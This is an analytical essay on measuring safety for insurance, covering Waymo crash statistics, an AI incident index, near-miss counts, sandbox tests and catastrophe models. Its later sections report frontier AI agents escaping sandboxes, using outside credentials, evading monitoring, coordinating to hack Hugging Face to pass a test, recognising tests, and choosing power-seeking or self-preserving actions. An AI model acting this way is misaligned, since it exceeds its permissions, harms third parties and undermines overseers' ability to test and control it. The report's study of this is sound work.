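One bias probably works against Waymo, because the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for the company's cars as for the average person. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are at least twice the average.

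### Why injury crashes give a clear answer

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution. For 183 crashes, the 95 percent range is about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 percent. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles of driving. Even if crashes clustered enough to make their variance five times the mean, the range for the reduction would only widen to between 76 and 88 percent.

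Injury crashes are common enough to make such a test easy. When the benchmark is known this precisely, a company has 80 percent power to detect an 80 percent reduction once it has driven far enough that human drivers would be expected to have about 7 crashes. To detect a 50 percent reduction, it must drive far enough for about 24 expected crashes. These numbers are lower than those for comparing two short periods because only the company's crash count varies much by chance.

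| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles to detect an 80% reduction | Miles to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 2 million | 6 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 4 million | 15 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 34 million | 114 million |
| Death (US average) | 0.012 | 600 million | 2 billion |

Waymo has driven far enough to test the first three outcomes but not deaths.

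No single crash can dominate a count, but a single city can. The last column below repeats the comparison with each city left out.

| City | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Overall reduction without this city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% | 84% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% | 73% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% | 85% |
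| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% | 82% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% | 82% |
| All | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | |

San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes because its human crash rate, 6.71 per million miles, is nearly three times that of Los Angeles. San Francisco's benchmark therefore has a large effect on the exact figure of 82 percent, but not on the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes.

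The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS researchers read the reports on driverless cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo in driverless operation, a rate 68 percent below the human one. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

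The institute's independent analysis uses Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that Waymo filed. It found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo's own comparison shows its largest reduction. The institute's figure covers police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's covers injury crashes. But if injury crashes in San Francisco had also fallen by only 35 percent, Waymo's overall reduction would be 52 percent.

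### Whether Waymo has become safer over time

The 82 percent figure compares Waymo with human drivers and pools all its driverless miles, so it doesn't show whether the cars have improved. Waymo explains that splitting the data by software release would reduce statistical power. But an older example on the same web page allows a rough comparison. It lists 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in the first 71.1 million miles. The current total is about 80 in 271.3 million miles, so there were about 46 in the next 200 million.

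The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. If it had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.2 percent of the time. The human benchmark hardly changed (1.65 at the time of the example and 1.61 now), so a move to easier streets is not an obvious explanation. A change in counting rules could explain the drop, since Waymo sometimes revises its methods and the version used in the example is unstated. With that reservation, this is good evidence that these crashes became rarer.

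Serious crashes are too few for a similar comparison. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 95 percent (range about 85 to 99 percent). Waymo's release for March 2026 implies three such crashes against 50 expected, so none occurred in the following three months, when human drivers would have had about eight.

Missing police reports may partly explain why that quarter shows so few serious crashes. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo classes it as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Recent months can therefore look safer than they were, as they do in incident databases.

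### Too few miles to compare deaths

Scanlon and colleagues report 39,345 US road deaths in 2024, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At these rates, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles.

The national rate is only a rough guide to the streets where Waymo drives. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Awan reports that on surface streets, the national average is three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. The same 271.3 million miles might therefore result in about one death on streets like Boston's and about ten on streets like Memphis's.

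Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test its rate of fatal crashes. Its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. If none was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate. If one was fatal, the upper limit would be about 1.7, which is above the human rate.

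Kalra and Paddock (2016) anticipated this problem in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND. By 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles, too few to compare injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, with the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than people. Waymo has now driven almost that far. At its recent pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, it would reach 600 million miles in early 2028, enough to detect an 80 percent reduction in the death rate, and 2 billion in about 2035, enough to detect a halving.

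Scanlon and colleagues warn that performance in minor crashes may not predict severe outcomes, although fewer injuries would normally suggest fewer deaths. Fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or two vehicles travelling in opposite directions. Waymo's record is reassuring on most of these. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against 72 expected, and 7 pedestrian crashes against 93 expected. Head-on crashes are the exception, with 9 airbag deployments against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than the average driver, but there isn't yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

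### One fault in every car

All these calculations assume that crashes are mostly independent. That is reasonable for human drivers, since one driver's mistake doesn't make thousands of others repeat it, but Waymo's cars share software. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the 648 crashes Waymo reported from June 2025 to April 2026 fall under just three software versions.

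The events of November 2026 show how a shared weakness might appear. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

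The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so the freeway problems can't affect it. Even on surface streets, a crash rate per mile doesn't measure the risk of a fault that affects the whole fleet. If a bad update could cause a disaster, the relevant exposure is the number of updates. Three versions without a disaster rule out only a risk above 63 percent per version, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 10 percent would take about 30 versions without a disaster. Waymo's testing before each release is better evidence about this risk than its mileage.

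A rare fault could cancel the whole benefit without yet appearing in the record. Over 200 million miles a year, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths annually. Suppose Waymo's cars killed nobody in ordinary driving, but on average once every 20 years a faulty update killed 50 people before the company stopped the fleet. The cars would then average 2.5 deaths a year, slightly more than human drivers would cause, yet there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing no deaths in a five-year record. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's ability to suspend service quickly may make such a disaster much less likely, but we can't rule it out from the injury record.

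Waymo's claim about injury crashes is convincing. On surface streets in these five areas, its cars have far fewer of them per mile than the average driver, and no plausible change to the benchmark removes the difference. An insurer could use the result to price ordinary injury claims, but it would need a separate charge for a fleet-wide failure, based on other evidence.

### What went into the incident index

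Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of deaths per mile for frontier AI systems. No regulator collects mandatory reports of these systems' failures, so they combined several public series into an index of incidents and another of usage. They divided each series by its own 2023 value and averaged the results. By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per use were 19.6 percent of their 2023 level.

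| Index | Series | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID entries on generative or frontier AI | about 2.2 times, 2023–2025 |
| Incidents | Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI | about 3 times, 2023–2025 |
| Incidents | OpenAI: notices received, content moderation and reports to NCMEC | 5.1 times, 2024–2025 |
| Incidents | Anthropic: banned accounts and reports to NCMEC | no usable 2023 figure |
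| Usage | Business spending on access to models, counted twice | 25 times, 2023–2025 |
| Usage | ChatGPT messages per day | 5.8 times, 2024–2025 |
| Usage | ChatGPT weekly users, Gemini monthly users and tokens (units of text) processed | not stated separately |

The incident series measure very different things. AIID entries mostly describe harm that happened, while account bans and content removals often record harm that a company prevented. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, such as a Canadian newspaper's case against OpenAI, which have little to do with how reliably a model works. The paper acknowledges that the index mixes actual harm with near misses and is the weaker of the two.

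The only pairing in which both series come from the same provider shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's incident series grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about 12 percent, compared with an average of 56 percent a year for the combined index. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some improvement, but this comparison offers little support for a fall of 80 percent.

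The result also depends on the usage measure. Business spending rose 25-fold, but many of the recorded incidents involve consumers. Mengesha and colleagues' figures, discussed earlier, imply that the number of US chatbot users grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If usage had grown only sevenfold, the same incident index would have fallen by 46 percent.

### A bulk action and missing base years

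In 2024, OpenAI removed a feature that made shared ChatGPT links discoverable. The automated removal of existing links accounted for over 80 percent of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals.

Suppose OpenAI had taken 100 other actions in 2024 and 300 in 2025. Including the bulk removal would add more than 400 to the 2024 count and turn a threefold rise into a fall of more than 40 percent. A single administrative decision would have determined the trend, much as Amazon's scan of its training data did for NCMEC's figures.

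Leaving it out was reasonable because removing a feature is not an incident. The exclusion also probably made the claimed improvement smaller, since including the removal would have raised the 2024 count. The paper discloses and explains the exclusion, but also publishing the result with the removal included would have made the check complete.

Missing data for 2023 are a more serious problem. Only the AIID and the lawsuits cover all three years properly. There is no 2023 figure for Anthropic's banned accounts, and two of OpenAI's three components also have no data for that year. Anthropic made no reports to NCMEC in 2023, so the index for those reports is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. A very small base can also make one series overwhelm an average. If a company's reports rose from 10 to 10,000, its index would be 1,000, and an average of four series would be at least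 250 whatever the others did.

### What the leave-one-out check can show

Trout and colleagues recalculated incidents per use with each series removed in turn. The 2025 figure ranged from 11.2 percent of the 2023 level when they left out ChatGPT's weekly users to 30.9 percent when they left out the AIID, so the fall was between 69 and 89 percent.

They then removed each possible pair of series in turn. Of the 45 versions with one or two series missing, 44 showed a fall. The exception was the version without the AIID and the lawsuits, where the incident index reached 145.8, which implies that incidents per use rose more than sevenfold. They attribute this partly to the missing data, and they are probably right that the rise isn't real. But they conclude that the result doesn't depend on any pair of sources, and it does depend on this one. Without it, the company data are too incomplete to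 show a trend in either direction.

The count of 44 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the versions reuse the same few series and 15 of them change only the usage index. Every version that shows a fall includes the AIID, the lawsuits or both.

Some of the published figures don't fit the method described. Four series that average 3.77 add up to about 15, so no two of them can average more than about 7.5, but the published figure is 145.8. Removing ChatGPT's weekly users could not raise the usage index from 19.26 to more than about 24, but the published value is 33.58. The calculation presumably handles missing years in a way the paper doesn't describe. This makes the ends of the leave-one-out range unreliable, although it probably doesn't change the direction. With the stated method, removing one incident series could not raise the ratio above about 26 percent.

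A leave-one-out check can show that a result depends on one source, but it can't detect a bias that most of the sources share, which is the larger danger here. The apparent fall would disappear if the share of incidents that get recorded had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but part of it could happen without anyone deciding to hide incidents. Journalists can't write 19 times as many articles just because people use AI 19 times as much, and some harm from 2025 will lead to lawsuits only in 2026 or later.

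Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing, which would make AI look safer than it is. They point out that the company series counts prevented harm, which makes AI look less safe, but nobody has measured either effect.

### What the index means for expected losses

The index gives a chatbot's invented refund policy and a death the same weight. The authors acknowledge that the fall in the ratio does not show how losses are distributed, and elsewhere in the report they argue that the worst losses are growing. If incidents per use really fell to 19.6 percent of their former level, a fivefold rise in mean severity would cancel the improvement. When a few incidents cause most of the harm, even a rise that large could be hard to detect.

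A lower rate also does not mean less harm overall. The incident index nearly quadrupled, so an insurer that charged each customer a fixed premium could face many more claims even as the technology became more reliable. Trout and colleagues sensibly recommend that premiums take account of how much a customer uses AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, carried out the analysis. Other contributors work for insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the report says they don't necessarily endorse every claim. A falling incident rate helps AI developers and makes AI agents look more insurable. The report's warnings about catastrophic losses also support the case for new kinds of insurance. These interests are a reason to check the calculation, and the report makes that easier by listing most of the calculation's weaknesses. It calls the conclusion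 "directional but not definitive" and says that three yearly figures can't establish a statistically significant trend.

Even "directional" is a slight overstatement if it refers to safety. Publicly recorded incidents did grow much more slowly than most measures of use. Frontier AI probably also became more reliable per use, as the cited tests of successive models suggest, but the index adds only weak evidence for this. An insurer shouldn't cut its price per use by 80 percent because of the index, or by any amount without separate evidence about severity.

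## Using near misses, tests and scenarios where past losses are too few

Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for a comparison of deaths, and there is no usable public table of losses from general-purpose AI. Evidence about the largest losses therefore has to come from other sources. Near misses and tests can provide thousands of observations within weeks, and scenarios can cover disasters that have never happened. None of these measures large losses directly, so an analyst needs further assumptions to link them to those losses.

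### Tens of thousands of AI agent incidents

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving frontier models. The figure came from unnamed sources rather than a company's disclosure. It covered cases where a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, hijacking a website, trying to avoid monitoring or escaping a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). It included both failed and successful attempts, some in real use and others in internal tests, including tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

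Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, contrasted that figure with the "dozens" OpenAI had mentioned days earlier. But "toll" normally refers to harm, and the increase that week was in the number of known incidents. Most of these were near misses at worst, so it would make no sense to add them to the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025.

The figure of 20,000 incidents also can't be compared with another period's count, because it has no stated period or exposure. Mills notes that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small failure rate produces many incidents. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 incidents. If a developer doubled its testing, it would record twice as many incidents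 even if the model hadn't changed.

The count also depends on how hard people look and what they treat as one incident. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to more and more websites. The agents had made close to 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki, exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. An analyst could record this as tens of thousands of incidents or as one, since much of it apparently came from the same group of agents.

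Published catalogues are no better for counting incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating that its compilers found in their own evaluations. It adds 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company published more than how its models behaved.

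### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that frequent small events reveal the risk of rare large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed, a company that halved its near misses would also halve its major injuries.

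The ratio of injuries to deaths isn't fixed. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, private employers recorded 3.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2009 and 2.8 in 2019, a fall of 22 percent. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in both years. With about 5,000 deaths a year, random variation is too small to have hidden a 22 percent fall. The ratio can change partly because deaths and other injuries have different causes. Transport accidents account for about 40 percent of US workplace deaths but only a small share of other injuries.

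In 2004, BP's Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low injury rate was a misleading guide to the risk of such a disaster. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, and preventing these does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

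Near misses therefore have to be separated by cause:

expected disasters = sum over causes of (near misses × chance that one becomes a disaster)

Suppose an AI agent has 10,000 near misses a year. In 9,900 of them it tries to get around a blocked website, which leads to disaster one time in a million. In the other 100 it misuses access to a payment system, which leads to disaster one time in 10,000. Each cause accounts for about half of the expected disasters, so eliminating either one would cut the risk of disaster by about half. But eliminating the first would cut near misses by 99 percent, while eliminating the second would cut them by 1 percent.

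### What near misses can add

Near misses are useful because changes in their number can be detected quickly. If a developer expects 10,000 independent near misses in the first period, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of only 4 percent, by the rule of thumb for counts. If the near misses come in batches of 100, as they might when agents work in a swarm, the fall has to be about 36 percent for the same chance of detection. That is still a smaller change than most incident records could reveal.

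The total number of near misses tracks the largest losses only if the mix of causes and the chance that each kind of near miss becomes a disaster both stay roughly the same. The agent incidents give some reason to doubt this. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts traced several escapes to preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. The developers had also deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models hacked real systems while trying to complete their assigned security tests. Repairing the test environments would reduce the number of incidents but wouldn't change how the same models behave on a customer's network. The incidents are still relevant to real use, because a model that gets around obstacles to finish a test may do the same in ordinary work.

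Better safety can increase the number of recorded near misses. If a new monitoring system stops 90 of 100 harmful actions before they do damage, there will be 90 fewer recorded incidents and 90 more near misses. Analysts should therefore look at both numbers together, and at how close each near miss came to causing harm.

Rates are more useful than totals if they are precise. In a safety document covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. This rate has a clear denominator, but it is only an upper limit. The true rate could rise tenfold between periods, from 0.0005 to 0.005 percent, and the reported figure could stay the same.

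The details of one severe event can be more informative than a change in the total. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off because the test was unusual and the model was unreleased, but it still proved that agents can cooperate in this way. Minor violations would not have shown this, however many there were.

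### Controlled tests

In a controlled test, the developer chooses how many times to put a model in a risky situation and records every result. Two models can be tested in the same situations, so changes in incident reporting and growth in use don't affect the comparison.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The number of scenarios needed to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80 percent power is approximately

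scenarios per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Rates | Scenarios needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | 39% and 3.1% | about 20 |
| Mythos 5.2 and a model that fails half as often | 3.1% and 1.55% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 3.3% and 3.1% | about 120,000 |

The first row uses an exact test because the formula gives slightly too few scenarios for such small samples. A developer could detect the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in an afternoon, but would need a very large test before counting the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as an improvement. All three numbers apply only if the scenarios are independent, so 1,500 variations on ten basic situations would provide less information than 1,500 independent scenarios.

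Rates from different tests aren't comparable. Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3 percent in this test but 1.5 percent in the tests that Axios described, where the model couldn't solve the task without escaping. Comparing Mythos 5's 39 percent with the 1.5 percent would overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

Such a test measures only one of the three factors in the expected loss, the frequency of failures, and only in situations its designers thought of. The rate fell by a factor of about 13 between the two Mythos models. If customers gave the newer model 13 times as many opportunities to exceed its permissions, there would be about as many failures as before. If the newer model were also better at hacking, each failure might do more damage. The test could support a claim about the largest losses only if its scenarios resembled the ones that lead to them and the model behaved the same way in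 real use.

### When the model suspects a test

That last condition may not hold, because models often recognise tests. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model can also suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic therefore uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to influence one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum, cheema (2026) reports such scores in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema argues that Anthropic says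 almost nothing about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognised 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, it would have left the sandbox in 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or 5.4 percent, of the others, still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. For test recognition to explain the whole improvement, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92 percent of the scenarios, assuming that Mythos 5 recognised none. However, the 43 percent comes from a different set of transcripts, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test.

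A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use. One that treats a task as a security exercise may break out as part of the puzzle, but be more careful with a real customer's files. Developers could measure the effect by running each scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, or by suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness and repeating the run. Without such a measurement, a comparison between two models is least reliable when the newer one recognises tests more often, as it does here.

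### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

A test with 1,000 questions will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast such behaviours before they appear. Their method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same question. A question that the model almost always refuses may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful answer.

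1. Estimate p for each test question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions the model will receive in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

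The line is straight if the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three shapes that the largest values in big samples can take under fairly general conditions. The highest p among n questions, written p(n), then follows

−log p(n) = C × n^(−d)

where the data determine C and d. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The logarithm shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in questions. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

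Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to −log p.

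The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The simpler method was off by a factor of about 250. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method is usually good but occasionally very wrong, partly because it depends on only ten questions.

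The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions when developers gave it different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, these were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

Estimating p by sampling is expensive when p is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by altering the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from that version and correct for the difference:

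estimated p = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability of the answer in the real model ÷ its probability in the unsafe version]

If the unsafe version of the model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each time it does so counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This method gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside insurer usually couldn't use it.

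Their results also show that the number of samples can affect which model looks safer. When asked each of 313 harmful questions once, the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent. When asked each question 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions and Qwen to 64 percent. Wording matters just as much. Rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated p for another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 0.19.

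Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use, so sensitivity to wording is a problem for any forecast. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal violate that assumption. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while popular models answer billions of questions a day.

The theory here also describes only how likely a model is to produce a dangerous answer, not how much harm the answer does. Two models could have the same forecast even if one gave much better instructions for a chemical attack. The method can show that a dangerous behaviour has become rarer, but an analyst studying large losses needs separate evidence about how much harm follows from it.

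### Catastrophe models

Insurers face a similar gap with hurricanes and earthquakes, because past claims rarely include the worst event that could happen. They use catastrophe models, which build up the loss in four steps:

1. List many possible events and estimate how often each would occur.
2. Work out which insured properties each event would affect, and how strongly.
3. Estimate the damage to each property.
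4. Apply the insurance terms, such as deductibles and limits, and add up the losses.

The expected annual loss is the sum over all events of frequency times loss. The model also gives the probability that losses in a year exceed any chosen amount. A simple version for AI might contain these made-up scenarios:

| Scenario | Average wait | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day outage at a large AI provider | 10 years | $200 million | $20 million |
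| Faulty update to a widely used agent | 50 years | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Cyberattack through shared AI software | 500 years | $50 billion | $100 million |

The cyberattack accounts for 63 percent of the expected loss of $160 million, although its frequency is the least certain number in the table. If such an attack really happened once every 200 years on average, the total would be $310 million. A developer could demonstrate that it had halved the frequency of outages, but halving it would lower the total by only 6 percent.

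Modellers can estimate how often hurricanes occur from more than a century of storm records and from atmospheric physics. They have no comparable records or theory for AI incidents. A scenario model can help estimate the largest AI losses only if it includes the events that cause them and there is evidence for how often those events would happen.

### The terrorism-insurance data call

The US government collects estimates of what terrorist attacks would cost insurers, because there is little history of such losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying the method for AI. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, certain insurers have to offer terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly data call that describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Participation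 has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate the total loss and how much of it they and the government would pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated total loss exceeded $240 billion.

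Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than these attacks and could set off others. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of many of the possible consequences, such as a cyberattack, whatever the cause. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001, and that the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They expect planners to find countermeasures while working through the scenarios, even if the loss estimates are poor.

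These are good reasons to try it, but the data call would be of limited use for comparing safety over time. It estimates the loss if an attack happens, not the probability of the attack. The scenario has also changed every year since at least 2020, so a lower total may only mean that the Treasury chose a less severe scenario. A version for AI could repeat one scenario every year, such as a week without the most widely used model. A rising estimate would then show that businesses had become more dependent on the model, but not that an outage had become more likely.

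The large number of insurers may also make the estimates seem more reliable than they are. More than 700 took part in 2017, but many could make the same errors if they use the same commercial software. Moody's is already developing a tool for part of the calculation.

### Borrowing a tail from another risk

Another way to fill the gap is to assume that AI losses resemble better-known ones. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these substitutes lookalike distributions. In one example, a company replaces its warehouse equipment with an AI-driven robot. The analyst starts with the known distribution for ordinary automation and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

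loss = ordinary loss with probability 1 − ε, or a draw from a heavy tail with probability ε

Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and that analysts revise both as data arrive. One objection is that the experts' choice determines the answer. Suppose ordinary incidents cost $5,000 on average and one incident in 1,000 comes from a power law that starts at $1 million and stops at $10 billion. The table uses values of the tail index α from three risks in the earlier comparison.

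| Borrowed tail | α | Expected loss per incident | Share from the tail | Fall in expected loss if ordinary losses halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital bills | 3 | $6,500 | 23% | 38% |
| Cybercrime complaints | 1.2 | $10,200 | 51% | 24% |
| Records lost in data breaches | 0.7 | $55,500 | 91% | 5% |

The same real improvement in ordinary losses reduces the expected loss by 38 percent or by 5 percent, depending on which risk AI is assumed to resemble. Using the same tail for both periods, like using a constant excess charge, gives no evidence about whether large losses changed. Using a lighter tail for the later period would make the improvement look much bigger, but the difference would come entirely from that assumption.

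New data correct a bad choice slowly because extreme losses are rare. If one incident in 1,000 causes an extreme loss, on average, a record of 1,000 incidents has a 37 percent chance of containing no extreme losses. Estimating the tail exponent α to within a useful range would take tens of thousands of incidents.

Theory doesn't settle the choice either. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, another 2025 paper by Perrier, describes an AI system that jumps to a harmful state when a control parameter, such as computing power, passes a critical value. The paper uses no data. If the parameter has a power-law tail with an index of 2 and the system's state grows with the square root of the excess over the critical value, the index for losses depends on how harm grows with the state. It is 4 if harm is proportional to the state, 2 if harm grows with the square of the state,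 and 1, which implies an infinite mean, if harm grows with the fourth power. The model doesn't determine which of these relationships is right.

Borrowing the tail of a loss distribution from another risk is easier to defend when the two risks share a mechanism. Cyber losses are a reasonable model for a fault in widely used AI software because one weakness can affect many customers at once. Hospital bills are a poor model because patients mostly fall ill separately. An analyst should choose the tail before seeing the results, explain the choice, and also publish the comparison between periods using at least one heavier and one lighter tail.
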